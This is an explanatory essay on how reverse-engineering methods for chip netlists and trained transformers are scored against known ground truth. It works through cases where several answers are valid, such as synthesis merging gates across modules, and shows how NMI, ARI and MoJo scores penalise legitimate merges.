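# When the reference answer is not unique: scoring interpretability methods against known ground truth

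## What is a reference answer, and how can more than one answer be correct?

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished system operates without access to its design. Security engineers reverse engineer microchips to look for malicious circuitry or counterfeit parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study trained neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers that no person wrote, and try to recover the algorithm those numbers carry out. Both groups have automated parts of the job and need to know whether their automatic methods work.

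Nobody knows the true inner workings of ordinary language models, the systems researchers care about most. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a benchmark of the same name, points out that researchers therefore cannot check directly on these models whether a procedure for judging explanations accepts the true ones and rejects the false ones. Explanations that experts worked out by hand can stand in for the truth, but they take a lot of work and are sometimes incomplete or wrong. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares the field to someone developing a microscope lens with no familiar object to try it on.

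In a ground-truth evaluation, researchers take a system whose design they know, run the interpretability method without giving it the design, and compare the method's output with a description of that design. This description, in whatever form the benchmark uses for scoring, is the reference answer.

This procedure assumes that the hidden description is the only correct one. The designer knows what they wrote, but other descriptions of the resulting model may also be correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, recommends building benchmarks with ground-truth circuits and, in the same passage, lists as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

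### Hiding the modules of a digital circuit

Chip designers usually write code at the register-transfer level (RTL) and rarely draw individual logic gates. RTL code specifies what the chip's registers store and how the stored values change on each clock tick. Designers divide the code into named modules, such as an adder or a serial port. A module can contain smaller modules, so the modules form a tree called the module hierarchy.

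Synthesis automatically translates and optimises this code into a gate-level netlist, which is a list of gates and storage elements with the wires that join them. *VeriLadder* (2026), a system for building datasets of hardware code, uses the tool Yosys for this step. According to *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019), a flat netlist lacks meaningful labels, module boundaries and the hierarchy above them. What remains is a "sea of gates", a phrase also used in *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 publications on hardware reverse engineering.

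A reverse engineer usually starts by partitioning the gates into groups that do not overlap, then tries to work out what each group does. Testing a method for the first step requires a netlist whose groups are already known. In *Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information*, Nathamuni-Venkatesan, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) took open-source designs such as processors and arithmetic units and had the synthesis tool flatten them completely. The exported file still recorded where each element had been in the source code, and they used that record as the "reference hierarchy". Each element then had two group numbers, one from the method and one from the source, and the score measured how well the two groupings agreed.

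### Hiding the program inside a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Each layer reads from these vectors, called the residual stream, and adds its result to them, so later layers can use it. Attention heads move information between positions in the sequence. An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, processes each position separately.

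RASP is a small programming language whose operations match what these components can do, and Tracr is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Lindner and colleagues compile one program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled model, an MLP marks each token 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, and an attention head then averages the marks. Tracr models always begin with an attention layer, so this one has an idle attention layer at the front. It also has an idle MLP at the end. A method under test receives the weights, and the program is the reference answer.

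Most compiled weights are zero, unlike the weights of networks that learn from data. Gupta and colleagues therefore train new transformers to contain a circuit of their choosing, called an implanted circuit. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a given behaviour. The training penalises the network when its internals respond to tampering differently from the chosen design. InterpBench contains 86 such models.

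Researchers check a proposed circuit by ablation, which means overwriting some of the network's internal values and watching the output. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the three usual replacements: zeros, averages over many inputs, and values saved from a run on a different input. A circuit has high faithfulness if it still reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside it.

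An interchange intervention uses the same kind of swap to test a proposed algorithm. We run the network on one input, but replace a chosen internal value with the value it takes on another input, and then make the matching swap in the algorithm. If the algorithm describes the network's internals, the two outputs should agree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps for which the outputs agree.

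Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It computes two hidden values:

- h₁ = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input
- h₂ = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. Only an input of two ones gives a sum above 1 (0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05), so the network is right on all four possible inputs.

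Another possible hypothesis is that h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second. To test it, we can run the network on (0, 1) but give h₁ the value it has on (1, 0). Both variables in the proposed algorithm are then 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, which is less than 1, and outputs "false". There are 32 such swaps, 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each hidden value. The network and the algorithm disagree on six of them, so the IIA is 81.25%, even though their outputs always match when nothing is swapped.

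In both the hardware test and the network test, somebody writes a readable description, a tool turns it into something unreadable, and the method has to recover the description. But the two tests use different kinds of reference. The hardware reference is a module hierarchy, which assigns every gate to a module and partly records how people chose to organise their work. The network reference is an implanted circuit, which leaves out most of the network's possible connections and is a causal claim that these parts produce the output and the others do not. One can at least imagine showing that a causal claim is false, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a designer's choice of module boundaries to be false rather than just unhelpful.

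### Five ways to differ from the reference

Suppose a method's answer does not match the reference. Quite different things may have happened.

A method's answer may describe the same algorithm as the reference in less or more detail. If the RTL has an adder and an accumulator register as separate modules and the method returns them as one group, the answer is a merge. If the method divides a 32-bit register into four groups of eight bits, the answer is a split. Both a merge and a split can still be accurate. Published methods also differ in the level of detail they aim for. According to Karadağ and colleagues, some look for whole functional cores, some for single registers and arithmetic operations, and some only for the boundary between a chip's data-handling and control parts. In neural networks, the reference for one InterpBench model assigns each step of its algorithm to an entire layer,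 so a method that identified the one working head in that layer would give a more detailed answer than the reference.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define precisely when a coarse description is still true. For example, a model of a computer's assembly code has less detail than a model of the bits in its memory, but is still fully accurate. They build coarse models from fine ones by dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. The coarse model counts as an abstraction only if intervening on it gives the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the fine model and then translating the outcome into coarse terms. Some coarse models fail this test, so a claim that something is "just a higher-level description" needs checking. If X is 0 or 1 and Y always equals X + 2, for instance, merging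 the two values of X while keeping the values of Y apart produces a coarse model that no longer determines Y.

An answer can also describe the right algorithm but place it in different components from the reference. When Gupta and colleagues implant a Tracr circuit, they assign each of its attention heads to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network. A method that names the neighbouring head is normally wrong, but it is right if training happened to leave a working copy of the computation there too. Similarly, a hardware gate that serves two modules after optimisation could be assigned to either, but the reference assigns it to only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) split every mechanistic explanation into a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (its place in the network). On their account, descriptions at different levels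 of abstraction can coexist, but two explanations at the same level conflict if they put the algorithm in different places, even if both pass every test.

Different algorithms can also produce the same outputs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP-style solutions to one task, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result. The other two count, using the fact that ten numbers without a repeat must include all ten values. If the network sorts and the method's answer is "it counts", the answer correctly describes what the network computes but not how, unless the network's internals are consistent with both algorithms. Méloux and colleagues search for this possibility.

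The hardware case is milder. A controller has to store its current state, and it can use many different binary codes to do so. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) includes an experiment that changed the register encoding of a test design without changing its behaviour. RTL recovered with a different encoding from the original would still do everything the original does, and most engineers would accept it. Whether it should count as a different algorithm depends on how much of the storage scheme one considers part of the algorithm.

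Some answers are wrong at every level of detail, and ground-truth evaluation exists to catch them. For example, a method is wrong if it attributes part of the x-counting model's computation to its first attention layer, which does nothing, or if it groups half of a serial port with a multiplier without a defensible reason.

Last, the answer may be correct and the reference wrong. Lindner and colleagues took a sorting program built with their own compiler and compressed its residual stream into fewer dimensions, training only the compression step. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly. But the original had stored each token's target position as a one-hot code (one slot per position, with a 1 in the right slot), and the compressed model appeared to store it as a single number. An answer that reported the single number would have been correct but scored as wrong against the compiler's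 labels. Lindner and colleagues concluded that those labels no longer gave the exact ground truth.

References that come from published human analyses have the same weakness. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated research agent's explanations with those of experts, and found that some disagreements were due to the expert explanations. Earlier work had labelled one attention head in the language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but over 150 samples of ordinary text, the head gave its highest attention score to the previous token only 42% of the time. I would not call the label simply false on that evidence, since the original analysis concerned one narrow task, but an agent that declined to repeat it had a reasonable case.

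*Aligning Netlist to Source Code using SynAlign* (2025) presents a tool that traces the gates in a netlist back to lines of source code. The paper states that even careful manual inspection cannot easily confirm whether a match is accurate, so a reference built from such matches could contain unnoticed errors.

### Why one score cannot tell them apart

A score against a single reference penalizes all five. In the test by Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues, the scoring function receives only two lists of group numbers, one from the method and one from the source, so it can't take into account what the gates compute. A merge that any engineer would accept and a gate placed in a senseless group both appear only as disagreements between the lists. A comparison between two lists of network components works the same way. The score's formula can penalize some kinds of mismatch more than others,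 but the penalty doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. If the reference contains a mistake, a method has to reproduce it to get full marks.

One response is to stop treating the reference as the standard. Geng and colleagues use InterpBench circuits and published human ones as references, but they do not assume that a reference must be better than the alternatives. They score the reference and the alternatives by how often each reproduces the full model's answers on held-out prompts, so an unfamiliar circuit can score just as well as the reference. However, unlike comparison with a reference, this test cannot distinguish a program that sorts from one that counts if both produce the same outputs.

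## How does synthesis give a netlist several valid module structures?

A synthesis tool has to produce a circuit that behaves as the RTL specifies, fits on the chip and runs fast enough. It doesn't have to preserve the designer's module boundaries, and it can often make the circuit smaller or faster by optimizing across them. As a result, some gates in the finished netlist implement logic from two modules, and some have no counterpart in any module.

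### What the tool does to the modules

In RTL, a module that uses an adder contains a named placeholder for it, and the adder's logic is defined separately. Flattening replaces every placeholder with a copy of the logic it stands for, until the whole design is a single module. YosysHQ's *Working with hierarchy*, part of the Yosys manual, describes a command that flattens every module except those marked to keep their boundaries.

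Flattening removes the module boundaries but can leave names that record them. AMD, which makes the synthesis tool Vivado, gives the example of a register control_reg inside inst_B, which is itself inside inst_A. In a flat netlist, the register is still named inst_A/inst_B/control_reg. Yosys stores the original path in a separate attribute, introduced in YosysHQ's code change *flatten*. For objects that Yosys named itself, it records the enclosing module only if the user asks. Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues took their reference hierarchy from such a record.

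Vivado can also restore modules after flattening the design. AMD's *Using Synthesis Settings* (2023) lists three settings for the hierarchy. With "none", the output has the same modules as the RTL, and with "full", only the top level remains. With "rebuilt", the tool flattens the design, optimises it and then reconstructs a hierarchy based on the original RTL. Seven of the eight strategies in AMD's *Vivado Preconfigured Strategies* use "rebuilt", so most users get it unless they change the setting.

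AMD describes the rebuilt hierarchy as "similar to the RTL". It can't promise an exact match, because after optimising across boundaries the tool has to put every gate in some module, including gates that no longer come from a single one. AMD's *Turn Off Cross-Boundary Optimization* (2025) warns that the process can pull extra logic into a module. Flattening can also affect names. In *Add option to not flatten hierarchy*, Herrenschmidt, who was working on the open-source processor Microwatt, complained that the names in Vivado's timing reports "can be pretty bogus" after flattening, and added a setting to turn it off.

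Once the module boundaries are gone, the tool can compare gates from different modules. One step described in YosysHQ's *Optimization passes* merges gates of the same type that have the same inputs. The inputs can be in a different order. In a Yosys tutorial chapter, also titled *Optimization passes*, the tool merges an adder for a + b with an adder for b + a. Vivado also merges registers that have the same input logic unless the user disables this, so if two modules each keep their own copy of a reset flag, one storage element may end up serving both. Yosys also deletes a register if it can determine that the stored value never changes.

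Arithmetic units can merge under a weaker condition. Two adders with different inputs can become one if the design never needs both results at the same time. Yosys checks whether two units can share hardware with a SAT solver, a program that looks for inputs satisfying a logical formula. After the merge, selectors in front of the remaining adder choose which inputs it receives. If the two original adders belonged to different modules, the shared adder belongs to each module part of the time, and the selectors may have no counterpart in either module's code.

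Sometimes the tool does the opposite and makes copies. A signal that drives many gates (one with high fan-out) can slow a circuit down, and duplicating its source divides the load. Efinix's *Synthesis Options* includes a setting that does this for any signal whose fan-out exceeds a chosen limit. Such duplicates also appear in commercial products. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2024) reverse engineered an FPGA (a chip whose logic is configured after manufacture) that controls vibration feedback in the iPhone 7. They recovered a netlist of 5,046 gates and removed 353 duplicates while preparing it for analysis.

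Deleting duplicate gates doesn't change the circuit's behaviour, but it can change the reference answer. Two identical gates might be copies that the synthesis tool made of one gate, or the designer might have written them in different modules and the tool left them alone. In the second case, deleting one makes the modules share a gate that they didn't share after synthesis.

Retiming moves registers from one side of a gate to the other, so that no signal has to pass through too much logic in one clock tick. Suppose the RTL computes a AND b and stores the result in a one-bit register. The tool can instead store a and b in two registers and put the AND gate after them. The result still arrives on the same tick, and AMD states that retiming preserves the circuit's behaviour and latency. But one stored bit has become two, and neither is the variable the designer declared. Retiming is off by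 default for most of AMD's devices and on for its Versal family, so the same source can produce different registers on different chips.

Synthesis can change a module's function even when it keeps the module's boundary. One Yosys step passes constants and unused signals across module boundaries, so the logic on the other side can shrink. For instance, if a designer uses an up/down counter but fixes it to count up, the tool can remove the logic for counting down. The module may still be called an up/down counter, but a method that reports an up counter has described the gates correctly.

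FPGAs add a further complication because they build most of their logic from lookup tables instead of individual gates. A lookup table is a small memory that can hold any function of a few inputs. Klix and colleagues found 1,619 multiplexers (selectors) packed into the iPhone chip's lookup tables together with other logic. If a table combines a selector from one module with an AND gate from another, assigning the whole table to either module is partly wrong.

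### Three gates and two modules

A small example shows how these steps produce more than one answer. A half adder adds two bits, a and b. Its sum output is a XOR b, which is 1 when the bits differ, and its carry output is a AND b, which is 1 when both are 1. An equality comparator outputs 1 when the bits are the same, and can be built as a XOR b followed by a NOT gate.

Suppose a designer writes these as two modules and connects both to the same a and b. The source then has four gates: an XOR and an AND in the half adder, and an XOR and a NOT in the comparator. Synthesis does the following:

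1. It flattens the design. Yosys searches for duplicates within one module at a time, so until this step it cannot compare the two XORs.
2. It finds that the XORs have the same type and the same inputs.
3. It deletes one XOR and connects whatever that gate was driving to the output of the other.

Three gates remain. The XOR produces the sum and feeds the NOT, which produces the equality signal. The AND produces the carry. All three outputs are the same as before for each of the four possible inputs.

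Now the XOR belongs to both modules. Without it, the half adder has no sum output and the comparator's NOT has no input. Groups in a partition can't overlap, so a reference partition must group the XOR with either the AND or the NOT.

The software's merging order may determine which module gets the shared XOR. In YosysHQ's published source code, the merging step keeps whichever duplicate comes first in its internal list, unless the designer has protected the other one. The surviving gate keeps its own name and takes nothing from the deleted gate. If the benchmark takes its reference from gate names, the XOR belongs to the half adder when the half adder's gate comes first and to the comparator otherwise. The deleted gate's output wire can survive as a second name for the same signal, so someone who also checks the wires could notice that both modules use the XOR. They would still have to assign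 it to one module if the reference must be a partition.

A second designer might not think of a half adder, and instead write one module with a single AND gate and another that computes XNOR, the inverse of XOR, using an XOR and a NOT. The XNOR module outputs both the XOR signal and its inverse. This source starts with only three gates, so synthesis merges nothing, and the flat netlist is identical to the first designer's. A third designer could write a half adder and a separate inverter, and a fourth could put everything in one module.

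| Modules in the source | Gates the designer wrote | Groups in the final netlist |
|---|---|---|
| Half adder, comparator | XOR + AND, XOR + NOT | XOR + AND and NOT, or AND and XOR + NOT |
| AND module, XNOR module | AND, XOR + NOT | AND and XOR + NOT |
| Half adder, inverter | XOR + AND, NOT | XOR + AND and NOT |
| One module | XOR + AND + NOT | XOR + AND + NOT |

All four sources produce the same three gates, so no person or algorithm can tell from the gates which designer made them. An algorithm that always gives the same answer for the same netlist must therefore miss the reference for at least some of the sources.

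The example depends on the available gates. If the chip's library includes an XNOR gate, the tool might build the comparator from that alone, and the two modules would share no gates. In a full chip, the surrounding circuit would also provide some evidence. If the sum and carry both feed further stages of an adder, a half adder is the natural reading, though the designer may have drawn the boundary elsewhere.

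### The assumption of one true partition

Hardware researchers knew about this problem before the current benchmarks. In *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering*, Meade, Shamsi and colleagues (2018) tried to recover words, sets of bits that together store one value, such as a 16-bit number. They identified three difficulties in evaluating any method for this: it is hard to find a score that compares methods fairly, words can overlap, and more than one reference could be correct.

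They gave several possible causes of overlap. Synthesis might merge redundant signals, as happened to the XORs. A wire might also carry parts of different words at different times, depending on control signals. They thought the worst case was probably a mistake in the original code that carries through to the netlist, because the overlap would then be real but unintended.

Meade and colleagues also observed that the meaning of the source code can change the reference without changing the netlist. They don't give an example, but a designer could declare a single eight-bit register called status, using the first three bits for a mode and the rest for a count, or declare a three-bit register called mode and a five-bit register called count. Both versions can produce the same eight storage elements with the same wires, but the reference has one word in the first case and two in the second. Synthesis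 has not merged or moved anything here, and the two sources differ only in how the designer named the bits. The second seems to me to describe the circuit better, even if the first is what somebody wrote.

Meade and colleagues raised these cases but then set them aside. They wrote that, apart from possible multiple interpretations, one can assume "only one unique ground truth partition per gate-level netlist". They took this partition from the words in the RTL and scored each method's output against it using normalized mutual information. For the MSP430 processor, one of their test designs, the reference partition divided 734 register pins into 133 words.

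This is a reasonable way to start an experiment. A netlist that came from one source file has one recorded set of words, which can serve as the reference for scoring. Limiting the test to registers also avoids shared logic gates like the XOR in the example. But the assumption concerns how the netlist was made, and the method's only input is the netlist. The assumption is also weaker if synthesis merges equivalent registers or retimes them, because the registers in the netlist then no longer correspond one to one with the bits in the source.

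### Cleaner netlists, easier tests

A benchmark can avoid much of the ambiguity by preventing the tool from optimising across modules. Vivado has a property for this, and AMD's *KEEP_HIERARCHY* (2025) describes its three values. TRUE blocks all optimisation across a module boundary, SOFT allows only constants to pass through it, and FALSE allows all optimisation across it. With TRUE, the half adder and the comparator would each keep their own XOR, so every gate would belong to only one module and the first designer's netlist would differ from the second's.

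But keeping the module boundaries produces a netlist unlike those that reverse engineers are likely to meet. AMD notes that it can make a design take up more of the chip, and Herrenschmidt expected worse timing from the Microwatt setting. Companies that sell chips have good reasons to avoid both, especially since Vivado optimises across modules by default.

Some published evaluations nevertheless use the easier kind of netlist. Karadağ and colleagues list "overly idealized assumptions" among the field's technical problems. They found that researchers had tested some methods on unoptimised netlists, with no merging of logic across module boundaries, and others on netlists that contained only arithmetic. They cite a single publication for the missing merging, so this doesn't show how common it is. Still, a high score on a netlist without merging is hard to interpret, because the method may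 be good at finding modules or may depend on boundaries that normal synthesis would have blurred.

Several methods look for a chip's control logic by searching for a small group of gates connected in a loop, since a controller's next state depends on its current one. In their netlist of the iPhone chip, Klix and colleagues found a single loop-connected group of more than 5,000 gates, in which every gate can influence every other. The controllers were so interwoven that they often couldn't separate them by hand either. I would be cautious about any reference that assigns each of those gates to exactly one controller, even if it came from Apple's source code.

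Karadağ and colleagues recommend testing methods on complex netlists made with several optimisation strategies, with realistic errors added. This would show whether a method still works after ordinary synthesis. But it would also bring back the shared gates, and it is unclear how the reference should label them. It may not be possible to build a benchmark with both fully realistic netlists and a fully unambiguous reference.

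### Planted groups in networks

Network science has a general version of this problem in community detection, which divides a network's nodes into groups using only the links between them. To test a method, researchers often choose the groups in advance (a planted partition), generate an artificial network from them, and check whether the method recovers them. This is the same kind of ground-truth evaluation as hiding a chip's modules.

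Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, proved that the network alone does not determine the planted groups. They write T for the true groups, g for the process that generates links from them, and G = g(T) for the resulting network. Their theorem states that, for a fixed G, the problem of finding the T that produced it has no unique solution. The reason is that two different pairs of process and groups can give the same network:

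G = g₁(T₁) = g₂(T₂), where (g₁, T₁) ≠ (g₂, T₂)

Suppose a generator links two people with 80% probability if they are in the same group and 20% if they are not. Any grouping of the people could produce any friendship network, since no link is certain or impossible. But some groupings make a given network far more likely than others. The theorem is about which origins are possible, so it doesn't imply that all groupings are equally good guesses.

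The good guesses can differ too, as they do for a well-known social network. It records the ties between 34 members of a karate club that later split into two factions, which researchers commonly treat as the correct answer. Peel and colleagues scored many ways of dividing the members in two with a stochastic blockmodel, in which the chance of a link depends only on the groups of the two people. The scores had two distinct peaks. One was close to the factions, while the other, which was higher, divided the club into leaders and followers. When they scored the same network with a version of the model that allows some people to have many more ties than others, the best division was closer to the factions. Each division describes something real about the club.

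For netlists, we can make the theorem's point without probabilities. Yosys has a command that moves any chosen set of gates in a flat design into a new module, and YosysHQ suggests using it for reverse engineering. With one of the command's options set, flattening and cleaning the result restores the original netlist. So in principle, source code with any grouping of the gates could have produced the same flat netlist. Three gates have five partitions, and ten gates have 115,975.

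How unfair a benchmark is depends on how many of these hierarchies a competent engineer might have chosen. The total count is a poor measure because almost all of them would be absurd as designs. The half adder example has at least two that an engineer might have chosen.

Peel and colleagues also distinguish planted groups, which determine where the links go in an artificial network, from metadata, which are labels someone attached to the nodes, such as the karate club's factions. Metadata may have little to do with the links. Peel and colleagues argue that scoring a method against metadata therefore tests both the method and the relevance of the labels, and that the score cannot separate the two. A chip's module hierarchy is closer to metadata than to a planted partition in one respect, even though the benchmark's builder knows exactly how the netlist came about. The wires come from what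 the logic has to compute, so the flat netlist could have been identical if the designer had drawn the module boundaries differently around the same logic. The labels are still far from irrelevant, because designers tend to put strongly connected logic in the same module.

According to Karadağ and colleagues, several partitioning methods rely on that tendency by assuming that gates have more connections within a module than across its boundary. Peel and colleagues would call this an assumption about g, the process that turns groups into links. Peel and colleagues also proved that no partitioning method, or clustering method in general, does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. But chips are a tiny and unusual part of those problems, so a method that matches how engineers divide designs can still beat its rivals on chips.

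Netlists also contain information that the networks in the theorem lack. A social tie is just a link, but gates have types and wires have directions, so one can work out what any group of gates computes. For example, an engineer can use formal equivalence checking to confirm that a group of several hundred gates adds two 32-bit numbers. This is strong evidence that the group is a meaningful unit, because a random collection of gates would almost never do that. Function can therefore rule out many groupings that the connections alone would allow.

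Verifying what each group of gates computes does not always narrow the valid module structures to one. In the three-gate netlist, "a half adder and an inverter" and "an AND gate and an XNOR circuit" both accurately describe what the groups compute. An engineer could fully verify both descriptions and still not know which one the benchmark uses as its reference answer.

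## What do the usual partition scores do to a legitimate merge or split?

To score the groupings that methods return, hardware benchmarks mostly use measures from statistics and network science, where people have long compared different ways of dividing the same objects. These measures penalise merges, splits and misplaced gates by different amounts, so a sensible merge can lower the score more than a real mistake does.

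### How the scores work

Call the reference partition T and the recovered partition P. Normalized mutual information (NMI) starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about the module of a randomly chosen gate:

H(T) = −Σᵢ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of all gates that belong to module i. H(P) is the same quantity for the recovered groups, with q(j) as the share of gates in group j. If p(i, j) is the share of gates that belong both to module i and to group j, the mutual information is

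I(T, P) = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i, j) log₂ [p(i, j) / (p(i) q(j))]

This is the amount of uncertainty about a gate's module that disappears once we know its group. Dividing it by different entropies gives three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Homogeneity = I / H(T). It equals 1 if every recovered group lies inside a single module.
- Completeness = I / H(P). It equals 1 if every module lies inside a single recovered group.
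- NMI = 2I / (H(T) + H(P)). This is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness.

Papers normalise I in different ways, so they can report slightly different NMIs for the same pair of partitions. *Complex Networks and the Drug Repositioning Problem* (2026), for example, divides I by the geometric mean of the two entropies.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) works with pairs of gates. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the two partitions agree, either by keeping both gates together or by keeping them apart. In a large netlist most pairs are apart in any reasonable partition, so the plain index is high for almost every answer. The ARI corrects for agreement by chance. Let M be the number of pairs, R the number together in the reference, G the number together in the recovered partition, and S the number together in both. Then

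ARI = (S − RG/M) / ((R + G)/2 − RG/M)

Identical partitions score 1 and random ones score about 0.

MoJo distance comes from software engineering, where researchers use it to compare ways of dividing a program into subsystems. It is the smallest number of moves and joins needed to turn the recovered partition into the reference, so lower is better. A move takes one gate out of its group and puts it in another group or a new one. A join combines two whole groups. No single step splits a group, so separating two modules takes one move for each gate taken out.

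### Twelve gates in three modules

Suppose a netlist has 12 gates, which the reference groups into an adder, a subtractor and a comparator of four gates each. One method returns the adder and subtractor as a single arithmetic unit of eight gates. A second splits the comparator into two pairs of gates. A third matches the reference except that it puts one adder gate with the subtractor.

For the merge, H(T) is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The recovered groups have eight and four gates, so H(P) is 0.918. A gate's module determines its group, so I is also 0.918, and the NMI is 2 × 0.918 / (1.585 + 0.918) = 0.73. The gates form 66 pairs. The reference puts both gates in the same module for 18 of these pairs, and the merged answer puts both in the same group for 34, including all 18. Chance agreement is 18 × 34 / 66 = 9.27, so the ARI is (18 − 9.27) / (26 − 9.27) = 0.52.

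The table gives the same scores for the other two answers, and for two further answers that help to calibrate them.

| Answer | NMI | ARI | Homogeneity | Completeness | MoJo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adder and subtractor merged | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1 | 4 |
| Comparator split into two pairs | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| One adder gate in the subtractor | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Two adder gates in the subtractor | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 2 |
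| Every gate in its own group | 0.61 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 9 |

The merge scores lower than the answer with one misplaced gate on NMI, ARI and MoJo. Yet many engineers would accept "arithmetic unit" as a description of the eight gates, while the misplaced gate leaves the adder unable to add and the subtractor with an unneeded gate. Even an answer that moves half of the adder's gates, two of them, to the subtractor scores slightly higher than the merge on NMI and more clearly higher on ARI.

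The penalty comes from the number of gate pairs on which the answer and the reference disagree. Merging two modules of four gates joins 4 × 4 = 16 pairs that the reference keeps apart. The misplaced gate separates three pairs and joins four, seven in total. The gap widens with larger modules. With 32 gates in each, the merge creates 1,024 disagreements and the misplaced gate only 63. A method that describes a chip at a coarser level than its designer can therefore score far lower than one that works at the designer's level and makes several mistakes.

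The split fares better because it affects fewer gates and separates only four pairs of them, so it scores above the misplaced gate on both NMI and ARI. The two tie at 1 on MoJo. If the split is sensible, the NMI ranking is reasonable, but NMI would give the same 0.90 to any division of the comparator into two pairs of gates, including one that makes no sense.

MoJo also depends on which partition we edit into the other. If we edit the reference into the recovered partition, the merge takes one join, the split takes two moves and the misplaced gate takes one move. Some versions use the smaller of the counts from the two directions, which is 1 for all three answers.

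### Telling a merge from a misplaced gate

Homogeneity and completeness distinguish the three answers if we read them together. A pure merge has completeness 1 and homogeneity below 1, because no module is divided but some groups contain more than one module. A pure split has homogeneity 1 and completeness below 1. For the misplaced gate, both are below 1. NMI averages the two scores, so we can't tell from NMI alone which kind of difference we have.

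An answer can score perfectly on homogeneity or completeness without being useful. Leaving every gate in its own group gives homogeneity 1, and putting the whole chip in one group gives completeness 1. The two scores can show that an answer differs from the reference only in its level of detail, but someone still has to judge whether that level makes sense.

Homogeneity and completeness can also both be below 1 when no gate is in the wrong place. Suppose a method merges the adder and subtractor and splits the comparator. Homogeneity is then 0.58 and completeness 0.73, although the answer consists of one pure merge and one pure split. We can see this only in the table of overlaps, which lists how many gates each module shares with each group. A gate may be in the wrong place if a module is divided between groups and also shares one of those groups with another module. None of the three modules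 does both here.

Even the table of overlaps fails when a gate could validly belong to more than one group. In the half adder example, the XOR could go with either the AND or the NOT. If the reference has one grouping and the method returns the other, homogeneity, completeness and NMI are all 0.27. The ARI is −0.5, below the average for random groupings. MoJo is the mildest, at one move, but a plain error could also be one move. The table shows the warning sign too, although both groupings are valid.

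### Why hardware researchers use NMI

Meade and colleagues turned to NMI because earlier evaluations were easy to satisfy. Researchers had reported how much of a circuit their method covered, or how many complete words it found. If a method merges words A and B, one could argue that it found both, even though it lost the boundary between them. With NMI, the merge lowers the score, and a method that puts everything in one group scores 0. Meade and colleagues also wanted a score that was fair whether the reference was coarse or fine, and cited network science research that had found NMI suitable for this.

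They compared three methods of their own with a simple baseline that groups registers by shared control signals. REWIND groups register pins whose input logic has a similar structure, REBUS starts from known words and follows the data through the netlist, and REPCA compares compressed lists of structural features. The table gives the average NMI over the settings they tried, or a range where they reported separate averages for different search depths. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the NMI of an answer that puts every pin in its own group, calculated from the number of pins and the entropy they list for each reference.

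| Design | Pins | Reference words | Control signals | REPCA | REWIND | REBUS | Every pin alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 6,720 | 405 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| MSP430 | 734 | 133 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.41–0.69 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.79 |
| MC8051 | 578 | 121 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.57–0.82 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.83 |
| RSA | 295 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.62 |

(The calculation takes the listed entropies as natural logarithms. In base 2, a typical MSP430 pin would have to belong to a word of more than 30 bits, on a 16-bit processor.)

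Leaving every pin in its own group scores surprisingly well, and on the first three designs REBUS is within about 0.02 of that score. We would expect this if REBUS joined very few pins, but it could also be a coincidence, because quite different partitions can have the same NMI. Homogeneity and completeness would have distinguished these explanations. The 0.90 for control signals on RSA is much more informative, because ungrouped pins would score only 0.62 there.

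The last column also shows that NMI scores are not comparable between coarse and fine references. The same empty answer scores 0.62 when the reference has 16 words and 0.83 when it has 121. An NMI of 0.80 is therefore a good result on RSA but not on MC8051.

None of these averages distinguishes a wrong word from a different valid one. A method that split the status register in the earlier example into its mode and its count would lose points, no matter how well the split matched the way the circuit uses the bits.

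### A threshold for a good score

Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues adopted NMI on the recommendation of Meade and colleagues and added a rule for interpreting it. They wrote that an NMI below 0.5 means the grouping has little information about the actual hierarchy, while 0.5 or more means the method has inferred the hierarchy to a significant degree. Their method groups elements that are close together on the FPGA and have similar surrounding logic. Its NMI averaged 0.73 over 13 designs and was never below 0.55.

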